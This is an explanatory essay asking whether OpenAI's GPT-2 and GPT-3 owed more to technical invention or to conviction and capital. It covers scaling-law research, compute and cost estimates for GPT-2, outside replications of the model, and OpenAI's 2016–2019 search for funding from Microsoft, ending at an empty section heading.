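# Were GPT-2 and GPT-3 products of conviction and capital or of technical invention?

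## The claim, and what already existed before GPT-2

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text. The American laboratory OpenAI announced them in February 2019 and May 2020. GPT-2 wrote English fluent enough to surprise people in the field. GPT-3, which is 117 times larger, could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples given before the question. Both kept the basic design of a model that OpenAI had published in 2018, which started a long argument about how much of the achievement was technical invention. On one view, OpenAI invented rather little, but it believed that a much larger model would work and found the money to build one.

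People who hold this view often quote Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, that "the ideas were all there". He said the field had lacked data and computing power, and also "conviction", the belief that existing ideas would work with enough of both. Gwern Branwen used the remark as an epigraph in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, and concluded that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions".

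The remark is weaker evidence about GPT-3 than its place in that essay suggests. Fridman recorded the conversation around January 2020, before GPT-3 came out, and had asked about the previous ten years of deep learning in general. Sutskever was also talking about supervised data, meaning examples that come with the right answer attached, whereas GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from raw text. He said that neural networks had for years been the best method for almost nothing, and that it was "pretty rational" to ignore them until hard benchmarks produced undeniable evidence. When he returned to the subject in November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he split the history into periods. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates them as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then research again, all give or take a few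 years. By those dates, GPT-2 belongs to the first age of research.

### Three claims in one

The popular view bundles together three claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

The *methods claim* is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 needed no important new technique. One can test this by comparing their designs with earlier publications and seeing how quickly outsiders could rebuild the models from the papers alone. A new step would count against the claim if, without it, training failed or produced a much worse model. Even Branwen, who thought competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily if they wished, warned readers not to underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved.

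The *belief claim* is that other laboratories had the methods and the money but did not think scaling would be worthwhile. It is the hardest claim to check because it is about people's reasons. The fact that a richer laboratory built nothing similar is weak evidence, since its managers may have preferred other projects or had no product in mind. Good evidence would be a proposal that managers turned down because they expected the gains to stop. A rival that tried hard and failed would be evidence against the claim.

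The *money claim* is that anyone with conviction and enough money can reach the frontier. Unlike the other two claims, it is tested again each time someone founds a well-funded laboratory. Newcomers who catch up using published methods are evidence for it, while those who have conviction and spend heavily but still fall short are evidence against it.

Conviction and capital also need separate evidence, because Google and OpenAI were short of different things. Google had plenty of money but, on Branwen's reading, too little conviction. OpenAI had the conviction but had to change its corporate form to raise the money.

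### What counts as an invention

Whether the methods claim is true depends largely on what counts as technical invention. The narrowest definition includes only a new architecture (the arrangement of computations inside the network) or a new training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve). A wider definition adds engineering methods that make large training runs possible, such as a way to spread one model across hundreds of chips. The widest also includes empirical discoveries that researchers make by using familiar tools at a new scale.

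Someone who accepts only the narrow definition can readily grant the methods claim, but someone who also counts discoveries can't, because learning that a plain network gains new abilities as it grows is a result even if every part of the network is old. Much of the disagreement about GPT-3 comes from this choice of definition, so this section keeps the three kinds separate when looking at what was already public.

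### The basic quantities

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in its neural network, and their count, N, is the model's size. During training, the computer compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens processed in training.

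The loss is the average prediction error. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is one in four, the loss is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, or 2 bits using a base-two logarithm. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero because language is partly unpredictable.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP. A simple rule gives it:

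C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction, so the total is three times 2. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which surveyed how much arithmetic well-known AI systems had used, applied the same factors of 2 and 3. Some writers, including 12 Grams of Carbon in *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, replace D with the batch size (tokens per training step) times the number of steps, which gives the same result.

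One example is a language model that Google researchers trained in 2018 using the Transformer, the network design on which the GPT models are built. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reported 4.9 billion parameters and ten passes through a text collection of about a billion words. If one word counts as one token, D is about 10^10, and the rule gives 6 × 4.9 × 10^9 × 10^10, or roughly 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Totals this large are usually given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the run took about 3.4 petaflop/s-days. The total can also be checked against the hardware. The run lasted 13 hours, and the team's largest models ran at about 6 × 10^15 operations a second, which gives 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within about 5%, which is closer than usual for this kind of calculation.

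### What was public by the end of 2018

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading language models before it were mostly recurrent networks, which work through a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so each step has to wait for the one before it. In a Transformer, each position draws directly on other positions in the text, with weights that the network computes (the "attention" of the title). Training can then handle every position in a passage at once, which suits chips built to do many multiplications in parallel. It also took little compute. OpenAI estimated the paper's training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a thirtieth of the Google run above.

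How much GPT-3 owes to the Transformer is disputed. Branwen guessed that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well, at greater expense, and that the Transformer's main advantage was efficiency. But in the experiments behind OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, as 12 Grams of Carbon summarises them, recurrent networks levelled off as they grew, while Transformers kept improving. The methods claim still holds, because OpenAI took the Transformer ready-made from Google. But the experiments rule out the stronger claim that ideas hardly mattered and any network would have worked.

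OpenAI took its first step in June 2018 with GPT-1, by Alec Radford and colleagues. They pretrained a Transformer to predict the next token in the text of books, then trained it further on labelled examples for each task. Google's BERT, by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, followed in October. It learned to fill in words hidden from a passage, using the context on both sides. It also needed further training for each task, and it did extremely well on the standard tests of language understanding. By the end of the year, two laboratories had shown that a Transformer could learn a great deal from unlabelled text before being trained for a specific task. Filling gaps works well for classifying a sentence or finding an answer in it, but of the two objectives, only next-token prediction gives a natural way to write the next paragraph.

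Size was not new either. The 4.9-billion-parameter Google model appeared in November 2018, three months before GPT-2, and had more than three times GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. Three of its creators (Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani) had also worked on the original Transformer. The contribution of Shazeer and colleagues was engineering. In the standard way of using many chips, each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text, and the chips then add up their corrections. This stops working once a model no longer fits in a single chip's memory. *Mesh-TensorFlow* is a programming language in which the user names each dimension of each array of numbers, then states which dimensions to split across which side of a grid of processors. For the Transformer, the team split the text along one side of the grid, and the vocabulary, the attention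 units and the widest internal layers along the other. On 512 processor cores, the largest models ran at more than half of the theoretical top speed.

By the wider definition this is invention, and very large models depend on methods of this general kind. It also makes the claim about belief harder to state, because people at Google did believe in larger language models, enough to design new software for them, and they reported that scaling greatly improved quality. But they trained this model on a benchmark that shuffles its sentences, and they scored their models on translation and on predicting words in that benchmark. OpenAI's researchers later complained, in a passage that Branwen quotes, that the shuffling "removes all long-range structure". A model trained on such text cannot learn how one paragraph leads to the next, so size alone could not have made it a GPT-2.

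### Evidence that scale was predictable

If public evidence already showed that larger models would perform better, acting on it took less conviction and ignoring it was less excusable. The best evidence came from Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each dataset into portions, starting as small as a thousandth of the whole or less and roughly doubling each time, and searched for the best model size for each. The work used about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the graphics chips most laboratories train on).

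In all four fields, the error followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative exponent. This is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and one can extend the line to predict the error with more data. For models that predict words, the exponent was about −0.066, so ten times the data cuts the loss by about 14% (10^−0.066 ≈ 0.86). The best model size grew more slowly than the data, with an exponent of about 0.69, so ten times the data needed about five times the parameters and, by the 6ND rule, around fifty times the compute.

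Hestness and colleagues also compared quite different networks and found that a better architecture lowered the whole line but hardly changed its slope. They described the search for architectures as dependent on "unreliable epiphany", and larger datasets and more computation as the lower-risk complement. This was much of the case for scaling, published fourteen months before GPT-2 by researchers at a company other than OpenAI. Their paper cited similar, earlier curves from a language task in 2001 and from Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 in 2016. The first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, Dario Amodei, later joined OpenAI and co-wrote *AI and compute*.

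A reasonable person could still have read these results and decided not to invest. Language had the flattest curve of the four fields. At that slope, halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much data, whereas for images, with an exponent of −0.35, it takes about seven times as much. Hestness and colleagues noted that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Their networks were recurrent, and their largest runs kept running out of GPU memory. They expected that fixing this would require substantial software changes, of the sort *Mesh-TensorFlow* supplied a year later. They had also measured error against data, while OpenAI later bet largely on model size. As late as September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* described the effect of model size on error as not yet quantified in a form that allowed predictions.

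The larger gap was in knowing what a model with a lower loss could do. A curve of this kind predicts a bigger model's average error, but not whether the model will be able to translate, do sums or follow an example. Anyone who paid for a very large model in 2018 because of Hestness and colleagues' results would have had a fairly good idea of its loss without knowing which abilities it would have.

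### Two arguments for compute

OpenAI made its own case for paying attention to compute in *AI and compute*, published in May 2018. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. (The first version gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records.) Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have given about 7-fold growth over the same period, assuming a doubling every two years. The trend later slowed, and the doubling time for 2012 to 2022 was closer to six months.

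The data points run from AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser, which trained on two GPUs in less than a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's sister company DeepMind. Branwen cites OpenAI's estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, over 500 times as much as the Google language model described above. So at least one of OpenAI's rivals was already willing to put an enormous amount of compute into a single project, though for a board game rather than a language model.

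In *AI and compute*, OpenAI explained the growth in compute partly by money, since researchers had accepted the rising expense, and partly by their success in spreading a single training run over more and more chips. That success is engineering invention, although people sometimes cite the analysis as proof that spending drives progress. Between 2014 and 2016, for instance, adding chips brought diminishing returns. That limit rose only with faster, more specialised hardware and with methods that could use many chips at once, such as much larger batches. OpenAI named algorithmic innovation and data as drivers of progress alongside compute, and charted compute because it is easy to count. The analysis ends with a list of important results that needed very little compute, including the Transformer.

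The other text is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay published a month after GPT-2 by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had eventually won by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their systems. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and a simpler method that could use more computation overtook them. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

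Sutton's essay mentions neither language models nor larger budgets, though readers have often taken it as a forecast of GPT-3 or as advice to spend more. Its argument rests on the falling price of computation, which makes far more of it available to everybody over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. In the figures from *AI and compute*, that fall in price accounts for the factor of 7. The remaining factor of about 40,000 came from specialised chips, techniques for using many chips together, and people who paid for them without waiting for prices to fall. The essay objects only to the wrong kind of method, and it calls for a certain kind of invention by asking researchers to look for methods that keep improving as computation grows.

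Sutton does not regard GPT-style models as a clear instance of the lesson either. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel noted that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether the models are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation, but Sutton said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from human writing. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

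## GPT-2: what changed from GPT-1 and what it cost

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, eight months after GPT-1. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes the model as "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Readers can check this description because *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) specifies GPT-1 in detail, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) does the same for most of GPT-2.

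| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | New, borrowed or only larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1,542 million | only larger |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | only larger |
| Width (numbers representing each token) | 768 | 1,600 | only larger |
| Context length | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | only larger |
| Batch size | 64 passages | 512 passages | only larger |
| Vocabulary | 40,000 merges | 50,257 tokens, built up from bytes | borrowed, with a new rule |
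| Layer normalization | after each sub-block | before each sub-block, plus one at the end | borrowed |
| Initial parameter values | one fixed spread | smaller in deeper models | new, but minor |
| Training text | over 7,000 books | about 8 million web pages | new collection |
| Further training for each task | yes | no | borrowed and extended |

Half of the rows show only an increase in scale. (Context length is how much text the model can take into account at once.) The changes to the network itself are small.

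GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte pair encoding, a 2015 method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. OpenAI started from the 256 possible bytes instead, so the model can read and write any text. Starting from every Unicode character would have used more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. Merging by frequency alone wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the team forbade merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces.

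Layer normalization rescales the numbers passing through a network so that they stay in a similar range. Each Transformer layer has two sub-blocks, which each add their output to a running total. GPT-1 normalized after the addition, as the original Transformer did. GPT-2 instead normalizes each sub-block's input, which avoids rescaling the running total and makes deep networks easier to train. Radford and colleagues compared this to an arrangement that image-recognition researchers had published in 2016. They also divided the starting weights of the layers that feed the total by the square root of the number of sub-blocks, a factor of about ten for a 48-layer model. They reported no runs without these changes, so the paper doesn't show whether a 48-layer model would have trained badly in the old arrangement.

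The largest change from GPT-1 was the training text. Most earlier language models had learned from one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was far bigger than any of these, but OpenAI found in its first experiments, as other researchers had, that much of the text was unintelligible. Paying people to sort it would have cost too much. OpenAI instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for posts that other users like. After cleaning and removing duplicates, the 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, a collection OpenAI called WebText. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

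The team wanted variety because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of tasks. For instance, a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives the English, and a model will predict the English better if it has learned some French. The team speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way without labelled examples.

### What the model could do without further training

To test the idea, Radford and colleagues trained four models with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. (OpenAI later gave the three smaller sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million.) They specified tasks only through the text in the prompt. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get a translation, they gave the model pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new English sentence and another equals sign. They called this "zero-shot", although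 the prompts for translation and question answering contained worked examples, much like the few-shot prompts that later made GPT-3 famous.

| Test | Largest GPT-2 model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (perplexity, lower is better) | 8.6 | 99.8, previous best |
| WikiText-103, encyclopedia text (perplexity) | 17.5 | 18.3, previous best |
| One Billion Word, shuffled news sentences (perplexity) | 42.2 | 21.8, previous best |
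| CoQA, reading comprehension (F1) | 55 | 89, humans |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best unsupervised system |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly worse than word-by-word substitution |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences; 32.8, best system |
| Natural Questions, factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that look things up |

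Perplexity is the loss in another form. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. F1, BLEU and ROUGE measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer, translation or summary, respectively, on a scale up to 100.

The model was strongest at predicting text, which is what OpenAI had trained it to do. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was a benchmark whose sentences are in shuffled order, on which Google had trained a larger model a few months earlier. Copying from the training text explains little of these results. When OpenAI removed every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with WebText, perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7.

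On the other tasks, the results were mostly poor. In reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, but it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. Its summaries muddled details like the number of cars in a crash, and scored barely higher than sentences picked at random. It also did poorly on factual questions, though these were hard for people too, and Alec Radford, the lead author, got only 17 out of 100. Radford and colleagues described the zero-shot performance as "far from use-able" in practice.

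The results were weak, but it was interesting that GPT-2 could do these tasks at all. Removing the "TL;DR:" prompt lowered the summarization score by 6.4 points, so the model had connected those characters with summarizing. It translated some French even though the filters had left only about 10 MB of French in WebText, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used for unsupervised translation. The scores also depended on model size. On the factual questions, the smallest model did no better than the 1% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of question.

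### Why the underfitting mattered

Radford and colleagues also found that all four models still underfitted WebText, meaning that they could have learned more from it. The models' loss on the training text was similar to their loss on text held back from training, and both losses fell as the models grew. Longer training still helped too. If the models had started to memorize, the loss on the training text would have kept falling while the loss on the held-back text stalled or rose, and a bigger model might only have made matters worse.

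OpenAI had not reached the limit of its method and could go further without a new idea or even a new dataset. Perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 35.1 to 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6 across the four model sizes, and the last step was still a fair-sized gain. In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected its scores on these tasks to rise with more compute and data, and noted that others had published similar hypotheses.

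Four models are not much evidence, though, and the team described its own trends across tasks as much noisier than those Hestness and colleagues had measured at Baidu. Underfitting also did not show whether to spend the next dollar on a larger model or on longer training.

### The price of one run

The GPT-2 paper gives neither the hardware nor the length of the training run, so every published cost is an outside estimate. The most careful early estimate is in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which puts the run at a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors and cites "the authors on Reddit" as its source. Google rented these processors for $8 an hour each, or from $2.40 if the customer accepted interruptions. For 32 processors over 168 hours, that comes to $43,008 at the full rate or $12,902 at the lowest.

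The often-cited figure of about $50,000 comes from Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2*, an August 2019 account of a copy of GPT-2 made at Brown University. It is the estimated cloud price of training that copy, not the amount OpenAI spent.

A third model, Grover, provides a check on these numbers. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained this news-writing model, which had GPT-2's architecture and size, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* puts the cost at $25,000 for two weeks on 256 TPU v3 cores, plus $10,000 for preparing the data. Google rented the TPU v3 in units of eight cores, so Grover also used 32 units, for twice as long and at the cheap rate, and $25,000 is about twice $12,902.

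Grover also gives a way to estimate GPT-2's compute. Grover trained for 800,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so D is about 4.2 × 10^11 and the 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If OpenAI's run went at the same speed for half the time, GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 22 petaflop/s-days. That is about six times the compute of Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model and little more than a hundredth of what DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero.

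All these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI also paid for salaries, the three smaller models, and trials with other data and vocabularies. Strubell and colleagues used the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing sentences, to estimate how much development can add. Training the program once would have cost at most $175 in the cloud, but the 4,789 training jobs used to develop it would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Nobody could have afforded to develop GPT-2 at that ratio. If the experiments cost ten times as much as the final run, which is only a guess, the total computing bill would have been around $470,000.

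### The copies

OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code because of concerns about misuse, then released the larger models in stages, ending with the full version in November 2019. For nine months, anyone who wanted the full model had to rebuild it, which makes GPT-2 a good test of the methods claim.

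By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) accepted that withholding the model could not stop motivated people from reproducing it.

The Brown copy is the most informative because its creators, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They took Grover's code, changed the training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the settings. They rebuilt WebText from its description and published the result as OpenWebText. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Google donated the computing time, so the students didn't have to pay the $50,000 themselves.

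They did have advantages that OpenAI had lacked. They started from code written by language-modelling specialists and knew beforehand that a model of this size would work. The skill required was still an obstacle for others. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who built a version alone, called Google's documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare" in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019). Even so, beginners rebuilt the model within six months, so it can't have depended on many trade secrets.

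### From $43,000 to about $40

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since worked on lowering the cost of matching GPT-2. In 2024 he trained a full-size model in 24 hours for $672, according to *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He rented one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for $28 an hour, whereas OpenAI's 32 processors would have cost $256 an hour. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a small open-source training program. Willison (2025) noted that a model it trained in 12 hours, at about $24 an hour or roughly $290 in total, slightly outperformed GPT-2.

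By the end of January 2026, training a model to GPT-2's level took three hours and cost $73. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, calculated that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by 60% a year. Apidog, a software company, reported on its blog the latest record with published details, which is 1.65 hours, from March 2026. At $24 an hour, that is about $40.

Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The software includes a faster way of computing attention, and the algorithms include Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters during training. The savings can be roughly divided between fewer operations and cheaper ones. The January run used eight H100 chips, each capable of at most about 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, three hours of training took about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/43 of the estimate for GPT-2 above.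 Cheaper operations would then account for the remaining factor of about 14 in the price.

These later runs aim to match GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks, and nanochat's network differs from GPT-2's in many details. Its January training text was a selection of educational web pages, which probably helps on tests that resemble exams. The $40 price therefore reflects seven years of other people's inventions and isn't evidence of how easy GPT-2 was in 2019, for which the relevant figure is $43,000.

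### What so small a wager can test

Whether its final training run cost $43,000 or several times that, GPT-2 provides very little evidence about the role of capital. Many university groups could have paid for that run, and one soon paid for a similar run to train Grover. OpenAI needed large sums in these years, but not because of GPT-2's training run.

GPT-2's low price meant that a team at Google could probably have run the experiment on an ordinary research budget, without persuading any executive that scaling would work. Google had the chips, a larger language model and the right people. Radford and colleagues thank a list of Google staff for help with the training infrastructure, among them Noam Shazeer and Youlong Cheng, who had built the 4.9-billion-parameter model. A lack of belief in scaling would explain why nobody at Google ran the experiment first, but it would be explained equally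 well if nobody there had thought of it, or had thought it worth a few months of work. There is no record here of managers turning down a proposal.

The dataset and the decision to test a model without training it for each task could be called inventions, which would count against the methods claim, but both had forerunners. The GPT-1 team had already tried its pretrained model on four kinds of task without further training, and other researchers had used language models directly to judge sentiment and solve commonsense puzzles. In 2018, Bryan McCann and colleagues wrote ten different tasks as plain text for a single model, though they trained it on labelled examples. OpenAI trained GPT-2 without labelled examples and tested the same model on every task. The result does count as an invention under the widest definition, which includes discoveries, since few people would have predicted that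 a next-word predictor could translate French after seeing so little of it.

WebText has the stronger case, because the choice of text affects the model's quality. OpenAI never published a GPT-2 trained on unfiltered web pages, so there is no direct comparison. But Zellers and colleagues found that their two smaller models beat GPT-2 models of the same size and design by more than 5 points of perplexity on news articles, and they thought the likely reason was that WebText also contains other kinds of writing. A switch to a better dataset in March 2026 helped cut nanochat's record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Google's larger model, trained on shuffled sentences, is a more extreme example of how the choice of text affects quality.

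The methods claim therefore holds for GPT-2's architecture and training objective, but not for its data. OpenAI's new idea about data was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and outsiders got only that paragraph. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team about the details of its model and evaluation. They never got through, but they built their copy anyway.

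## Who paid: OpenAI's search for money, 2016 to 2019

OpenAI could pay for GPT-2's final training run from donations. But by then it had spent almost two years looking for sums thousands of times larger, and in July 2019, five months after announcing GPT-2, it secured $1 billion from Microsoft. The search for that money is useful evidence of what OpenAI and its potential funders believed, because people who request or refuse hundreds of millions of dollars usually have to explain why in writing.

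Many of those reasons became public through lawsuits. Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI and one of its early donors, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the case, described the exhibits as a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support its claims. OpenAI has also published emails, which it selected to support its own account. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury rejected Musk's suit, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had missed a three-year deadline and did not rule on the merits, so the outcome leaves open whose version of these years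 is right.

### Computing at a discount

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

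Cloud companies, which rent out computers, also helped OpenAI. In a slide deck from August 2016, Microsoft staff noted that Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. The contract was up for renewal in September, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked his team within hours of OpenAI's founding whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part.

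Microsoft offered OpenAI computing worth $60 million at list price for $10 million, spread over three years. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released by both sides, includes the term sheet. Altman had told Musk it was a $50 million donation, presumably meaning the difference between the two figures. One clause would have had OpenAI "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk replied that this made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the clause.

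The real gift was smaller than $50 million, because a list price includes the seller's profit. In an email that appears in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer later wrote that the company had expected to lose $15 million on the deal. OpenAI paid $10 million, so the computing would have cost Microsoft about $25 million to provide. In return, Microsoft expected publicity for Azure, its cloud service, and a chance to attract software developers, neither of which required an opinion about whether larger neural networks would work.

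### Why OpenAI decided it needed billions

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

Sutskever explained the change in an update to Musk. Until recently, a laboratory with many GPUs could run more experiments than its rivals, but it could not run a single large one much faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs in one run, and an experiment 100 times larger took about as long as before. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times as a result. His new belief in compute thus followed an engineering advance, which made money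 more useful because a laboratory could now spend more of it on a single experiment. *AI and compute*, which OpenAI published a year later, also credited this advance.

In July 2017 Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. Spending would have to grow exponentially after that. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for OpenAI to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But he also listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to test each guess within seven to ten days.

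OpenAI's evidence came mainly from games. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) traces the company's realisation that it needed billions of dollars to its work on Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program that played against itself, so its opponents improved as it did. On 11 August 2017 the program beat leading human players in a one-against-one version. That November, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Szymon Sidor, who worked on the program, said of the Dota work that scaling up algorithms the team already had was usually the fastest way to improve. He said a good engineer was much more valuable to the team than someone who spent months on exotic models. People later said much the same about GPT-3.

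Such confidence could be misplaced. In the same July email, Sutskever wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years.

### Microsoft turns down the Dota project

OpenAI next wanted to win the full five-a-side game. Musk had already called Nadella in June 2017 to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs. After the August victory, Nadella congratulated Altman, who replied by asking for a partnership that would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices. Altman wrote that OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much".

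Nadella passed the request to his cloud executives. Jason Zander calculated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million, which made the deal "a non-starter". In an email that appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently elsewhere. Altman then made a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in exchange for further support. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35–50 million that OpenAI wanted.

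OpenAI took the Dota work to Google's cloud instead. That was an odd choice, since Altman had originally pitched the laboratory to Musk as a way for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. The finished system trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. That was far fewer GPUs than Musk had asked for.

Microsoft's executives were still arguing about OpenAI in January 2018. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how Microsoft would benefit, though he thought it was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was close and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited about a year earlier and seen no immediate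 breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, would have preferred work on extending human intellect, and suspected that the Dota project was meant to show that AI could "crush humans".

They were also afraid of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that it would leave "in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) also reports an email in which Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then produce a big innovation there.

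This refusal is the best evidence in the record for the belief claim, but it falls short in two ways. First, although several executives doubted that OpenAI was near a breakthrough, their main objections were that the deal would lose a lot of money and give Microsoft no share in the results. Nobody in the published emails argued that larger training runs would stop improving results. Second, Altman was asking for money to train an AI to play a video game, and a manager who refused that in 2017 might have been willing to pay for a large language model if someone had proposed one.

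### Why gifts were not enough

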